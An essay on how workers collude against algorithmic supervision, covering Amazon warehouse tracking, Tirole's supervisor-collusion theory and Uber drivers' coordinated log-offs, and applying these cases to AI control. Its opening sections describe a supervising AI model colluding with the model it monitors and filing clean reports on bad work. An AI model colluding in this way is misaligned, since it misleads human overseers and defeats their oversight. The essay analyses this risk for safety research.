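# What Workers' Collusion Against Algorithmic Supervision Suggests About Oversight of AI Agents

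## Algorithmic supervision, collusion and the question about AI agents

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign work, measure it, and reward or discipline workers. Ride-hailing apps match drivers with passengers and track their ratings, warehouse scanners time how long workers take to handle goods, and attendance systems record whether a nurse or a teacher came to work. Some workers have cooperated to defeat these systems. For example, drivers have logged off at the same moment to push up fares, and public employees have covered for one another in attendance records. Economists, sociologists and government auditors have studied these episodes, which are now also relevant to the oversight of AI. Developers have begun to use AI models to check the work of other AI models, and the checking model could in principle collude with the one it checks.

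Software that manages people is common, but the adoption figures cover much more than scoring. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 uses of such software, from drawing up schedules to tracking location and sanctioning poor performance. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firms had at least one of these tools, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. A firm that only uses a program to plan shifts counts as an adopter, and the program need not involve AI. Tools that evaluate workers give them the most direct reason to manipulate a score. These tools are less common outside the United States, with 35% of firms in the four European countries and 11% in Japan having one.

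### A shift in an Amazon warehouse

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes close supervision of this kind from the worker's side. Over two years, Cheon followed three online communities of Amazon warehouse workers and interviewed 16 of their members, none of whom was a manager. Each worked at a different warehouse, and the warehouses were spread across 12 US states.

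A picker collects items from the shelves. The shift starts when the picker scans a badge, which links every later scan to that person. For each item, the picker scans a container, the shelf location and the item itself, and the software times the gaps between scans. From these times it computes a "rate" in units per hour. Workers in the online communities put the standard for a new picker at a little over 200 and the peak-season standard at 420. A screen shows the worker's current rate, which moves up and down all day.

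Managers can see the same figures live on a laptop. If three to five minutes pass without a scan, the software logs "time off task", and the worker has to explain the gap. The manager may accept the explanation, or give a verbal warning and take the matter further. One interviewee said that more than two hours of logged time off task meant instant dismissal. A low rate can also lead to discipline and eventually dismissal. A worker at one warehouse said that reaching 99.6% of the target still counted as underperformance unless the manager saw a good excuse.

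CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes a similar system from the company's side, explaining why France's data protection authority fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million. The scanners there raised an error flag when a worker stored an item less than 1.25 seconds after scanning the previous one. They also recorded interruptions of one to ten minutes and, separately, idle periods of ten minutes or more. Managers used the data for weekly appraisals, and the company kept it for 31 days. The CNIL considered all three indicators unlawful. In December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that the indicators were lawful but the blanket 31-day storage was not, and it reduced the fine to €15 million, according to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026). PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M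 over warehouse monitoring* reports the court's reasoning that the 1.25-second flag served to catch storage errors and did not force anyone to work at a given speed.

### Four roles

Four roles recur wherever someone measures work for someone else, and they fit AI systems as well as people.

| Role | Meaning | In the warehouse | Among AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | The party that the work serves and that sets the rules | Amazon | The AI developer, or a firm that puts the agent to work |
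| Supervisor | Whoever or whatever watches the work and reports on it to the principal | The tracking software, and managers who walk the floor | A second AI model, and people who review some of the work |
| Monitored agent | A person or AI system whose work a supervisor observes and scores | The picker | The AI agent |
| Intermediary | A person with power to correct, excuse or enter data in an automated monitoring system | A manager who clears a logged idle period | An employee who can dismiss an automatic warning |

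An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and limited human direction, such as writing a program and then testing it. Economists also use "agent" for anyone who acts on a principal's behalf, so "monitored agent" can cover both a picker and an AI model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, likewise uses "principal" for the person or group that an AI agent acts for.

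Automated supervision in the warehouses still relied on human intermediaries, who are easy to overlook. Restocking stations or training a newcomer leaves few scans or none, so a manager or the worker has to type in what the worker was doing. When scanners log people out without warning or conveyor belts stop, somebody must decide whose idle minutes to excuse. Interviewees told Cheon and Erickson that managers could open and edit an individual's record, and one said that managers sometimes hid hours in the system to make their own throughput look better. That last claim comes from a worker and appears without a manager's reply, but anyone who can correct records can also falsify them. In the OECD survey, the most common worry among managers who use such tools, at 28%, was a related one, that nobody is clearly accountable for a wrong decision.

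### Gaming, shared tips and collusion

People often use "gaming the system" to describe different kinds of behaviour. Strictly, metric gaming means raising a measured score without delivering what the score is meant to measure, and one agent can do it alone. A picker with a badly scattered route logs out, waits five minutes while the software gives the route to someone else, and logs back in to get a better one.

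Workers also share tips, as when one explains the log-out trick in an online forum and readers try it on their own shifts. Warehouse workers in Cheon and Erickson's study learned much about the tracking system from online forums. They seldom traded advice face to face because the pace of work and the layout of the stations kept them apart. A popular forum can spread a trick across a whole company, but each reader who uses it benefits individually. Nobody has to keep a promise, and a reader who ignores the tip does not hurt the others.

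Collusion is coordination by two or more parties to gain at the principal's expense by breaking or exploiting its rules. It can run in two directions:

- Horizontal collusion takes place among the monitored agents themselves. One warehouse worker would ask a friend at a neighbouring station to scan an item for him after two or three minutes, so that the software never logged his absence.
- Vertical collusion joins a monitored agent with its supervisor or with an intermediary. A clerk marks an absent colleague as present, say, and takes a share of that day's pay.

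Either kind of collusion usually involves a side contract, a private understanding between the colluding parties that no court enforces. The friend who scans an item today expects the same favour tomorrow, and if it never comes, can only stop helping. Collusion can also be tacit, meaning that the parties reach it by watching and responding to each other's behaviour, without an explicit agreement. For example, couriers may see one another turning down badly paid orders and begin to do the same. Surge pricing automatically raises fares when ride requests exceed available drivers. Drivers who log off together to trigger it collude horizontally, whether they planned it in a chat group or fell into the habit by watching the fares.

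Other papers define collusion differently. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes it as a coordinated deviation from rules or norms for advantage at others' expense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* adds that the cooperation is generally secretive. Both descriptions fit price-fixing cartels better than they fit drivers. A driver who goes offline may break no rule, since the app lets drivers stop when they like, and a large log-off can happen in full view of the company. The definition used here therefore counts the joint exploitation of a rule as collusion and does not require secrecy.

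The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A firm can often stop lone gaming by choosing a better measure, and one software fix can make a shared tip useless to everyone who read it. A better measure does much less against vertical collusion, where the person who enters or corrects the measurements takes part. The distinction also helps avoid mistaking individual tricks for collusion. Cheon and Erickson found many tricks but little collective action, and they suggest that individual scoring and the company's resistance to unions may be part of the explanation.

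### AI control

AI control is the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems, even if their aims differ from their developers', by monitoring and limiting them. It is meant for cases where developers have tried to train a system to have the right aims and the training has failed without anyone noticing. When AI agents work quickly and in large numbers, people can't do all the monitoring themselves, so some of it falls to other AI models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that the developers of the most advanced systems increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations. It warns that human operators may then struggle to understand and verify the oversight itself. This arrangement depends on the supervising model reporting what the monitored model does wrong. If it doesn't, people receive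 a clean report on bad work, and they may be worse off than with no report because it gives them a reason to stop looking. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* finds that many of the promising approaches to building safe AI similarly rely on AI systems not cooperating with one another.

The terms used for workers' collusion have to be broadened somewhat to cover AI agents. A clerk who falsifies a register normally wants something in return, but two AI systems might not need such a bargain because, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out, they could share an unwanted aim from the start. According to the same survey, the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may not hold for systems that may communicate in ways very unlike ours, and it is hard to speak of simpler systems as intending to collude. "Collusion" among AI agents therefore describes what the systems do and who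 loses by it, without implying that they plotted it.

### Judging the workers

"Collusion" is not a moral judgment on workers either, since much of their coordination is a response to low pay or unfair measurement. Platform workers, who get their jobs through an app or website, often face low and unpredictable earnings and have little recourse when a company cuts off their access to work, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). In the warehouses, workers complained that break time counted against their rate, that a stalled conveyor belt was recorded as their own failure, and that they could lose a recorded hour by clocking out a minute late. When the measurement is that crude, a friend's scan that hides a trip to the toilet deceives the supervisor but harms hardly anyone. Cheon and Erickson even judge that the tricks they heard about mostly suit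 management, because they keep productivity rates high. This should reassure employers less than it seems to, though, because high rates don't necessarily reflect useful work.

Some coordination is also lawful collective action. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted Convention No. 193 on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch explains that the treaty extends freedom of association and collective bargaining to platform workers whether or not they count as employees. It also lets them ask for a written explanation and a review, with human involvement, when an automated decision suspends them or withholds their pay. Garcia (2026) notes in *ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy* that member states still have to ratify the convention and write it into their own law.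 Whether a joint log-off is a strike or price-fixing among independent businesses will therefore still depend on the country.

Collusion can still do harm. Passengers pay the higher fare, and patients find the clinic empty when a nurse has paid someone to sign the register. One has to ask in each case who was harmed and whether the rule was fair. AI raises a similar difficulty, which Idowu and colleagues call the boundary problem. Useful cooperation between agents can be hard to tell from harmful collusion, and penalties that are too harsh may suppress both.

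### The evidence

Knowledge of such collusion comes from very different sources. Economic theory can show when coordination would benefit those involved, given assumptions about who can observe what. Fare records show price jumps, but they cannot by themselves show that drivers agreed on anything. Interviews and fieldwork provide more direct evidence of an agreement, but only from people willing to talk about it. Experiments with workers and auditors can change one condition and hold the others constant, but often for modest stakes. Official records of falsified attendance and test scores concern real jobs and real money, but include only the cases that somebody caught. Experiments on AI agents are the most recent and become outdated fastest, because newer models soon replace the ones tested. The question for all these sources is what made coordination possible and what ended it.

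## What economic theory says about when monitored agents collude

When workers agree to hold out against a company's software, each can do better by breaking the agreement while the rest keep it, and no court will enforce it. Economists first studied this problem in price-fixing cartels, and from the 1980s they also studied firms in which a supervisor might side with the people being supervised. The resulting models show which agreements can survive and what it costs a principal to prevent them.

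### Agreements among the workers

Suppose two couriers serve the same district, and the app raises the pay for any order that nobody accepts. Both earn more if both turn down the badly paid orders. In invented figures, each then earns €120 in an evening, compared with €80 if both accept everything. If one quietly accepts orders while the other keeps refusing them, the one who accepts earns €180 and the other earns less than €80. Two drivers deciding whether to log off together face much the same game.

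On a single evening, each courier earns more by accepting orders, whatever the other does, so the agreement fails. It can hold if the two meet repeatedly and each holds out until the other cheats, then accepts everything from the next evening on. Whether this threat works depends on how much the couriers care about later evenings. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next evening's pay relative to tonight's.

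A courier who keeps the agreement earns 12 every evening, which is worth 12 + 12δ + 12δ² and so on, or 12/(1 − δ) in total. A courier who breaks it earns 18 once and 8 on every later evening, worth 18 + 8δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

12/(1 − δ) ≥ 18 + 8δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 12 ≥ 18 − 10δ, so δ must be at least 0.6. In general, with D for the gain from defecting, C for the gain from colluding and P for the payoff under punishment, the condition is

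δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

The threshold rises when the temptation is larger or the punishment is milder. If the company raised ordinary pay so that a courier earned 11 without any agreement, the threshold would rise from 0.6 to about 0.86. Better basic terms can therefore break up collusion without extra surveillance, because the couriers have less to lose when the agreement collapses.

Slow detection also helps the company. If the other courier takes several evenings to notice the cheating, the cheat collects 18 each evening until then. With a delay of k evenings, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.6, so the required discount factor rises quickly with k.

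| Evenings on which the cheat earns 18 | Lowest discount factor that sustains the agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.95 |

The discount factor also covers the chance that the couriers never meet again. If both are perfectly patient, it equals the probability of another evening together. Their agreement can last only if that probability is at least 60%, so they must expect to work about two and a half evenings together, counting the present one. When detection takes ten evenings, they must expect about 20. High turnover alone can therefore prevent an agreement that would suit everyone.

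A known end date makes collusion even harder to sustain. On the last evening, neither courier has a later punishment to fear, so both cheat. Since both will cheat on the last evening whatever happens, the threat of punishment no longer deters cheating on the evening before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier evening, back to the first. This argument assumes that each courier knows exactly how the other reasons. Economists have shown that cooperation can survive for a while in games with a fixed end if the players are unsure about each other.

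### When defection is hard to see

The couriers' rule also assumes that cheating is eventually discovered and that both couriers recognise it as cheating. Real colluders often have only indirect evidence. *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Matsushima and Kandori, 1998) studies long-term relationships in which each party has different and imperfect information about what the others did. Its leading example is a firm that can't see its rivals' secret price cuts and has to infer them from its own sales. Low sales may mean that a rival cheated or only that demand was weak. The rival sees different figures and may not know that it is suspected, so the two can't easily switch to punishment together. Communication helps because it gives the parties a shared account of what happened.

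Whether collusion can be sustained also depends on the form of the punishment. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2004), in *Collusion under Monitoring of Sales*, model cartels whose members see one another's sales but not prices, as in the price-fixing cartels for vitamins and for lysine, an animal feed additive. In their class of models, punishments that treat all members alike cannot sustain any collusion. Such a group has to treat its members differently according to their sales, which takes more organisation than having everyone return to competition.

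Collusion may still be possible, though, when colluders cannot watch each other. *Collusion Enforcement with Private Information and Private Monitoring* (Chan and Zhang, 2012) describes how a cartel could enforce an agreement without observing any member's prices, sales or costs. Poor observation does make collusion harder and calls for more elaborate arrangements.

Meeting the condition on δ makes collusion possible but doesn't guarantee it. Even two very patient couriers may both keep accepting every order, since neither gains by holding out alone. To reach the outcome that is better for both, they need some way to arrive at the same plan, whether openly or tacitly.

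### When the supervisor joins in

A principal who can't observe an agent's work can hire a supervisor to monitor it. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, asked what happens when the supervisor and the agent collude. The paper appeared in a journal in 1986, and most later theory of vertical collusion builds on it.

Tirole's main example is a workshop. A worker makes pieces, and the owner sees the pieces arrive but not how many are faulty. A production engineer counts the faulty pieces in a sample and reports the number. If the engineer and the worker cannot trade favours, an engineer on a fixed salary has no reason to lie, and the owner can safely base the worker's pay on the report.

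This arrangement breaks down when the worker can secretly do the engineer favours. Reported faults reduce the worker's pay, and the engineer loses nothing by hiding them, so even a small favour can persuade the engineer to do so. The owner could dock the engineer's pay for faulty pieces, hoping the engineer will pass the penalty on to the worker, but then the two do best by reporting few faults and splitting what they save. In the extreme case, where the engineer can always under-report and the owner never learns the true quality, the reports are worthless and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer. Tirole notes that this result depends on special assumptions. If the owner later sees some outcome related to quality, the engineer's pay can depend on that outcome, and supervision regains some value.

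Monitored agents usually repay a lenient supervisor with favours rather than money, because cash leaves evidence. Workers can repay a lenient foreman by not going on strike or complaining to the foreman's superiors. Defence contractors give jobs to officials they have dealt with, and can always say they hired the officials for their talent.

Tirole gives two reasons why a supervisor would side with the worker rather than with the owner, who pays the salary. First, the worker knows how good the work was, and so can tell whether the supervisor kept a promise to hide poor work, while the owner can hardly tell whether the supervisor was loyal. Second, people higher up tend to change posts more often, so the supervisor has a longer relationship with those below. The reverse can happen in an army, where conscripts pass through but officers have known each other for years, so the supervisor is more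 likely to collude with those above.

A long relationship helps the supervisor and the worker enforce their agreement to collude, just as it helps the two couriers. Tirole therefore sees a use for short relationships, such as moving supervisors between posts, hiring outside consultants and having anonymous referees judge journal articles. The drawback is that some knowledge is lost, since an engineer who has watched the same bench for years knows more about it than a newcomer.

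Firms can also guard against collusion with impersonal rules. A firm may forbid foremen to excuse absences, even though they know best who had a good reason, so that they cannot sell excuses to workers. Algorithmic management extends this idea by scoring everyone with the same formula, but it rarely removes discretion completely. The warehouse managers, for example, could edit idle time.

### The price of an honest report

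The theory also implies a minimum reward for honest reporting. Suppose a worker would pay a supervisor up to 100 to hide a failure, but 40% of any side payment is lost on the way. The supervisor would receive at most 60, so the reward for an honest report must be at least 60. The lecture notes *Moral Hazard* state the general rule that if a payment T is worth only kT to the supervisor, the reward for producing evidence must be at least k times what the worker has at stake. The principal pays this reward only when there is a failure to report. If one inspection in 20 finds a failure, a reward of 60 costs an average of 3 per inspection.

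Some of the loss comes from secrecy and paying in kind, since a favour may be worth less to the supervisor than it costs the worker. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) attributes part of it to the supervisor's aversion to risk. On this account, the loss depends on the size of the stake and the parties' attitudes to risk, so a fixed 40% is a simplification. The principal may not know how large the loss is, in which case a reward high enough to outbid every possible bribe could cost more than it saves. According to the lecture notes, the principal can do better by tolerating some collusion when k is random.

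Re-checks lower the reward needed for an honest report. Suppose that a second inspector re-checks 10% of cases and that a supervisor caught hiding a failure pays a penalty of 300. The expected penalty is 30, which halves the necessary reward from 60 to 30. If discovery also takes the 100 away from the worker, the worker will offer at most 90, which reaches the supervisor as 54. After subtracting the expected penalty of 30, a reward of 24 is enough. An experiment with auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat used re-checks.

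This arithmetic assumes that the supervisor treats a 10% chance of losing 300 the same as a certain loss of 30, and can pay the fine. It also assumes that the second inspector is honest. Tirole makes the same point about special police units that check the police, which he thinks don't solve everything.

Paying a supervisor 60 for each reported failure may also lead them to invent failures, or to threaten to do so unless the worker pays. The reward therefore works best when the supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it. Itoh (1991), in *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations*, recounts a related result by the economist Jean-Jacques Laffont: if supervisors are likely enough to abuse their position against workers, the principal does better to ignore individual scores and pay for the team's total.

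The worker may also pay the supervisor in advance not to inspect. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this possibility and a cost of supervising to Tirole's model. They find that the principal can disregard such bargains when supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. When inspections are slow and usually find nothing, it is harder to tell a supervisor who was paid not to inspect from one who inspected and found nothing.

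### When side contracts help the principal

Coordination among workers can help the principal. In *Regulating trade among agents*, Holmström and Milgrom (1990) worked out when private deals between workers do so, and Itoh restates and extends their result. These deals help by letting workers share risk, but only if the workers can also watch each other.

In the model, output depends on effort and luck. The firm can't see effort, so it pays for output, which makes pay uncertain. Workers dislike the uncertainty, so the firm has to pay them extra to accept it. Suppose this extra pay totals 100 for two identical workers whose luck is unrelated and who each earn a bonus on their own output. If the firm instead splits each bonus equally between them, their good and bad luck partly cancel out, and the extra pay falls to 50.

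Splitting the bonuses would normally weaken the incentive to work, because each worker keeps only half the return on extra effort. But if the two workers can see each other's effort and hold each other to a promise, they will consider their joint return, which splitting the bonuses doesn't change. They agree to work as hard as before, and the firm gets the same effort at a lower cost.

If workers can't see each other's effort, however, their ability to make private deals never makes the firm better off. They see only the outputs that the firm also sees, so a deal can add only insurance, in which the lucky worker compensates the unlucky one. Each worker then bears less of the consequences of slacking and so makes less effort. At best, the firm can design pay so that workers gain nothing from insuring each other.

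The benefit also disappears when both workers have the same luck. A rainstorm or a football match changes earnings for every driver in a city, and a firm can filter out such shocks by comparing drivers. It pays each driver less when the others do well, since the day was probably easy. Workers can defeat this comparison by agreeing to slow down together. Holmström and Milgrom show that private deals help the firm only if the correlation between the workers' luck is low enough. For two identical workers putting in the same effort, the threshold is one half.

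| Correlation between the workers' luck | Cost of risk if the firm compares them and they make no deals | Cost of risk if they watch each other and share bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 95 |

The model assumes that workers always keep their private promises. Itoh calls this assumption extreme, but no more extreme than the usual one, that workers break any promise that isn't in their immediate interest. Which assumption is closer to the truth for the couriers depends on their discount factor, which measures how much they value future payoffs.

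Another reason for caution about the good news is that a firm whose workers can see each other's effort might ask them to report on one another. If the workers made no private deals, a suitable reporting scheme could in theory give the firm the ideal outcome, so any deal could only make things worse. Itoh sets this possibility aside, arguing that contracts can rarely specify effort precisely enough. Workers can also agree on what to report. A norm against informing on colleagues serves as such an agreement if the group punishes informers and looks after anyone they expose.

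### What colluders hide from each other

In Tirole's model, the supervisor and worker both know what there is to hide, but parties to a deal often don't know each other's position, and each has a reason to misstate it. *Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (Laffont and Martimort, 1997) added this problem to the theory. Earlier models of incentives in groups assumed either that workers couldn't enforce private agreements or that the principal could block them at no cost. Laffont and Martimort instead let the colluders communicate and bargain while each keeps some information private, and work out which contracts withstand such collusion.

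Private information can prevent collusion even when both sides would gain from it. Suppose a worker would gain 100 if a clerk hid a failure, and no money is lost in passing a payment between them. A calm clerk would take the risk for 20, but a nervous one would want 70. The worker can't tell which kind the clerk is and thinks both are equally likely. An offer of 70 always succeeds and leaves the worker 30. An offer of 20 succeeds half the time and leaves 80, or 40 on average, so the worker offers 20. A nervous clerk refuses, although both would have gained from a deal at 80. Asking the clerk doesn't help much, because a calm clerk could claim to be nervous to get a larger payment.

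The principal benefits from such failures without having to detect anything, though how much depends on the contracts it can write. In theory, a principal that is fully free to ask questions and treat workers differently can make this kind of collusion harmless. A scheme that must treat everyone alike, such as a single formula for a whole workforce, is more vulnerable. Uniform rules leave a foreman no favors to sell, but they may make it easier for workers to collude with each other.

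Colluders' private information protects the principal less when it is correlated. Two workers on the same line both know whether the machines ran well, so a principal can check one worker's account against the other's. Without collusion, this comparison can bring out the truth at little cost, but matching reports are weak evidence if the workers could agree on them first. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) examines a group deciding on a shared public good whose members have correlated private information. When the members can collude, even the principal's best scheme falls short of the efficient result it would reach without collusion.

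Patient firms can also collude when they keep secrets from each other. *Optimal Collusion with Private Information* analyses firms that see each other's prices but not each other's costs. The cartel earns most when a firm with high costs gives up sales for a while, but the firm needs a reason to admit that its costs are high. The best schemes give it a larger expected share of the market later. When costs can take only certain distinct values, sufficiently patient firms can earn as much as if they knew each other's costs. Workers could trade favours in the same way if they expect to stay together long enough for the favours to be returned.

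### Six conditions to look for

The models yield six conditions that make collusion more likely. Each comes with a prediction that field studies, records or experiments can test.

1. A shared gain. Every party must expect more from colluding than from going it alone, after any loss in side payments. Collusion should fade when ordinary pay rises or when the company removes the bonus that coordination triggers.
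2. A way to coordinate. The parties need a channel or a visible signal to settle on the same plan. New chat groups should make joint action more common, and separating the workers should make it rarer.
3. Mutual observation. Colluders need some means of telling whether the others kept their word. Agreements should last longer where a defection shows up the same day than where it disappears among random changes in demand.
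4. Punishment of defectors. Somebody must be able and willing to make cheating costly, if only by ending the cooperation. Groups that can exclude or shame a member should hold together better than crowds of strangers.
5. Repeated contact. The parties must expect to deal with each other again. High turnover, known end dates and the rotation of supervisors should all reduce collusion.
6. A supervisor with something to gain. This applies to vertical collusion, and it extends to any intermediary who can alter the record. False reports should become rarer when honest reporting pays more or when re-checks carry a real penalty.

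None of the six conditions is required in every model. The cartel in Chan and Zhang's model can collude without observing its members' prices or sales, and Tirole allows that a sense of honour or a social custom can sustain collusion in a brief relationship. The conditions also interact. Very patient workers can collude despite slow detection, and a large temptation can break up even a close group.

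Theory cannot show how often these conditions hold. The 0.6 figure comes from made-up earnings for two couriers, and pay records don't reveal a real courier's discount factor. Tirole's own evidence was partly what he called "casual empiricism" and partly case studies, such as the sociologist Michel Crozier's account of foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly who usually sided with their workers. A lack of reported cases proves little either way, because successful collusion stays hidden and because, as Tirole points out, firms that expect collusion may already have changed their rules to prevent it.

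## Drivers who log off together to raise fares

The best-documented case of collusion against an algorithm is ride-hailing drivers logging off together to trigger surge pricing. The tactic works without help from anyone inside the company because the software of Uber, Lyft and similar companies counts only drivers whose apps are on. If enough drivers in one place turn off their apps, the software detects a shortage and adds a surge fee to the fare, even though the cars are parked nearby. The drivers then turn their apps back on and take passengers at the higher fare.

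### Forum posts and interviews

Mareike Möhlmann, Ola Henfridsson and Lior Zalmanson interviewed Uber drivers in London and New York and analysed 1,012 items from UberPeople.net, an online drivers' forum. The University of Warwick, where two of them worked, published a summary in August 2017 that quotes an exchange from the forum. One driver urged the others to "stay logged off until surge". Another warned that Uber would find out. The first replied that the company already knew, because it happened every week, and added, "Deactivation en masse coming soon." The researchers interpreted this as the announcement of a mass log-off, but the wording is ambiguous because "deactivation" usually means a company removing a driver from its app.

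*Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022) cites clearer forum posts. In a 2015 London thread, a driver explained that less supply and high demand meant a surge. In a 2016 thread about Los Angeles International Airport, a driver suggested that people take turns holding a sign at the entrance telling others to stay logged off until fares reached 2.5 times the normal level. Forum readers can't see who is following a plan, but a sign would at least have given every arriving driver the same instruction.

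The researchers also described tactics drivers could use alone. Some drivers ignored requests for UberPOOL, a service in which strangers share a car, or accepted the first passenger and then logged off to avoid a detour for the next. *Hands on the Wheel* (Möhlmann and Zalmanson, 2017) groups drivers' responses to the software into guessing, resisting, switching and gaming. Switching meant working for rival apps, which most of the drivers did. *How Uber drivers game the app and force surge pricing* (Solman, 2017) quotes the researchers as saying that drivers shared their stories on the forum, and that other drivers' similar stories created an urge to act.

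Forum posts can show that drivers proposed a log-off and understood why it might work, but not how many drivers took part or whether fares rose. Forum members may also differ from other drivers. Rosenblat and Stark (2016) gave this warning about their own study, *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, which used about 1,350 forum items and other records from 2014 and 2015. Some drivers in that study said they had experimented with gaming surge pricing, but the standard advice to newcomers was not to chase surges. Uber was already discouraging some attempts to game surge pricing. In September 2014 it told a driver that a passenger had complained of a trip cancelled to wait for a surge, and that more complaints could lead to deactivation.

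### The car park at Reagan National Airport

The fullest account of log-offs in practice comes from Reagan National Airport, just outside Washington, DC. In May 2019, WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges* described a car park where 120 to 150 drivers waited for the evening rush, sometimes for hours. Several times a night, they switched off their apps at the same time for a minute or two, then switched them back on once the fare had risen.

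The drivers timed their log-offs to flight arrivals. *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* (Youn, 2019) quotes an anonymous driver who said that they knew when the planes landed and all turned off their apps five minutes before. The surge then reached $10, $12 or sometimes $19, and everyone got it. The drivers said they did this because Uber paid too little and kept 35% to 40% of the fare.

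The car park met most of the theoretical conditions for collusion. All the drivers stood to gain, and they knew from the landing times when to act. They met several times a night, and because they were parked together, they could probably notice a car leaving early with a passenger. Neither report mentions any punishment for drivers who stayed online. The group may not have needed any, depending on how much a driver could earn by defecting.

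Lyft said that logging off together to raise fares violated its guidelines and could lead to deactivation. It also disputed the complaints about pay, saying that most drivers averaged $20 an hour. Uber said the behaviour was "neither widespread or permissible" and that it had technical safeguards against it. Drive United, an informal drivers' union, didn't deny the log-offs and described them as drivers working together within the companies' terms. About a week before the report, drivers around the world had turned off their apps for part or all of a day to protest publicly over pay and conditions. The software could not distinguish that strike from log-offs meant to raise the next fare.

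The surge amounts come from a driver's account, and outsiders had little way to check how common the tactic was. Digital Trends' *Uber drivers reportedly triggering higher fares through Surge Club* reported a month later that drivers had confirmed artificial surges across the country, contrary to Uber's statement. Zalmanson told Youn that only Uber could detect the pattern with near certainty. The companies' own data have not settled the matter, but Tripathy (2021), in *Optimal Strategies in Platform Economies*, reports conversations with researchers at Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, who said the company had observed drivers turning off their apps together to trigger surges.

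### A game between two drivers

Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, used a simple game to work out when logging off pays. Two drivers wait for an average of D passengers, where D lies between 1 and 2. With S drivers online, the fare is

- the base fare, if S is at least D;
- the base fare + the maximum surge × (D − S)/D, if S is less than D.

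Each driver either stays online or logs off briefly and returns before the software has lowered the fare again. If both make the same choice, they share the passengers equally. If only one logs off, the driver who stayed online is sure of a passenger, and the other gets the remaining D − 1 passengers on average.

Suppose the base fare is $10, the maximum surge is $10 and D is 1.5. If both drivers stay online, there is no surge, and each has a 75% chance of earning $10, for an expected $7.50. If one logs off, the surge is 10 × 0.5/1.5 = $3.33. The driver who stayed online earns $13.33, and the one who logged off has a 50% chance of earning the same fare, for an expected $6.67. If both log off, the fare rises to $20, and each has a 75% chance of earning it, for an expected $15.

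The table compares this case with two others at the same base fare. Demand does not react to price in any of them.

| Average passengers (D) | Maximum surge | Each driver, both online | Each driver, both offline | Only driver online | Only driver offline | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $5 | $6.00 | $9.00 | $10.83 | $2.17 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.5 | $10 | $7.50 | $15.00 | $13.33 | $6.67 | Stag hunt |
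| 1.8 | $10 | $9.00 | $18.00 | $14.44 | $11.56 | Both log off |

With 1.2 passengers, the drivers face a prisoner's dilemma, as the two couriers do. Both would gain from logging off together, but each does better by staying online, whatever the other does. Logging off together could still work among drivers who meet repeatedly, provided they give the next round at least 0.38 times the weight of the current one.

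With 1.5 passengers, the game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. If the other driver logs off, a driver earns more by logging off too, at $15 against $13.33. If the other stays online, staying online pays slightly more, at $7.50 against $6.67. Nobody has to punish defectors, because a driver who expects the others to log off has no reason to defect. The difficulty is being confident that they will, though in this example a driver only needs to think the chance is above one in three. A shared clock and a car park full of colleagues can give a driver that much confidence.

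With 1.8 passengers, a driver earns more by logging off whatever the other driver does, so the two need neither trust nor an agreement. This makes it hard to infer collusion from behaviour alone, since a record of both drivers going offline could reflect either an agreement or two separate decisions.

The results depend on passengers having few alternatives. Suppose that every extra dollar drives away 3% of passengers in the case with 1.8. A driver who logs off alone then earns about $8.10, less than the $9 each earns if both stay online. If both log off, each earns $12.60, but a driver who stays online while the other is off earns $14.44, so the game is again a prisoner's dilemma. Schröder and colleagues therefore suggest two remedies: better public transport, which gives passengers an alternative, and shared rides, which lower the demand for drivers.

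The game also leaves out drivers elsewhere in the city, whom surge pricing is supposed to attract. Drivers in Rosenblat and Stark's study said they sometimes converged on a surging area only to find that the surge had disappeared. An airport queue may be easier to protect from newcomers than a city street, but the model does not include this difference.

### What the fares show

To look for log-offs beyond Reagan National, Schröder and colleagues collected about 28 million Uber fare estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas on six continents between 31 May and 25 June 2019. Sixty-three routes began at airports, 23 at convention centres and 12 at train stations, and the other 39 were city trips. For each route they recorded a new estimate every 2 to 30 seconds over three to seven days.

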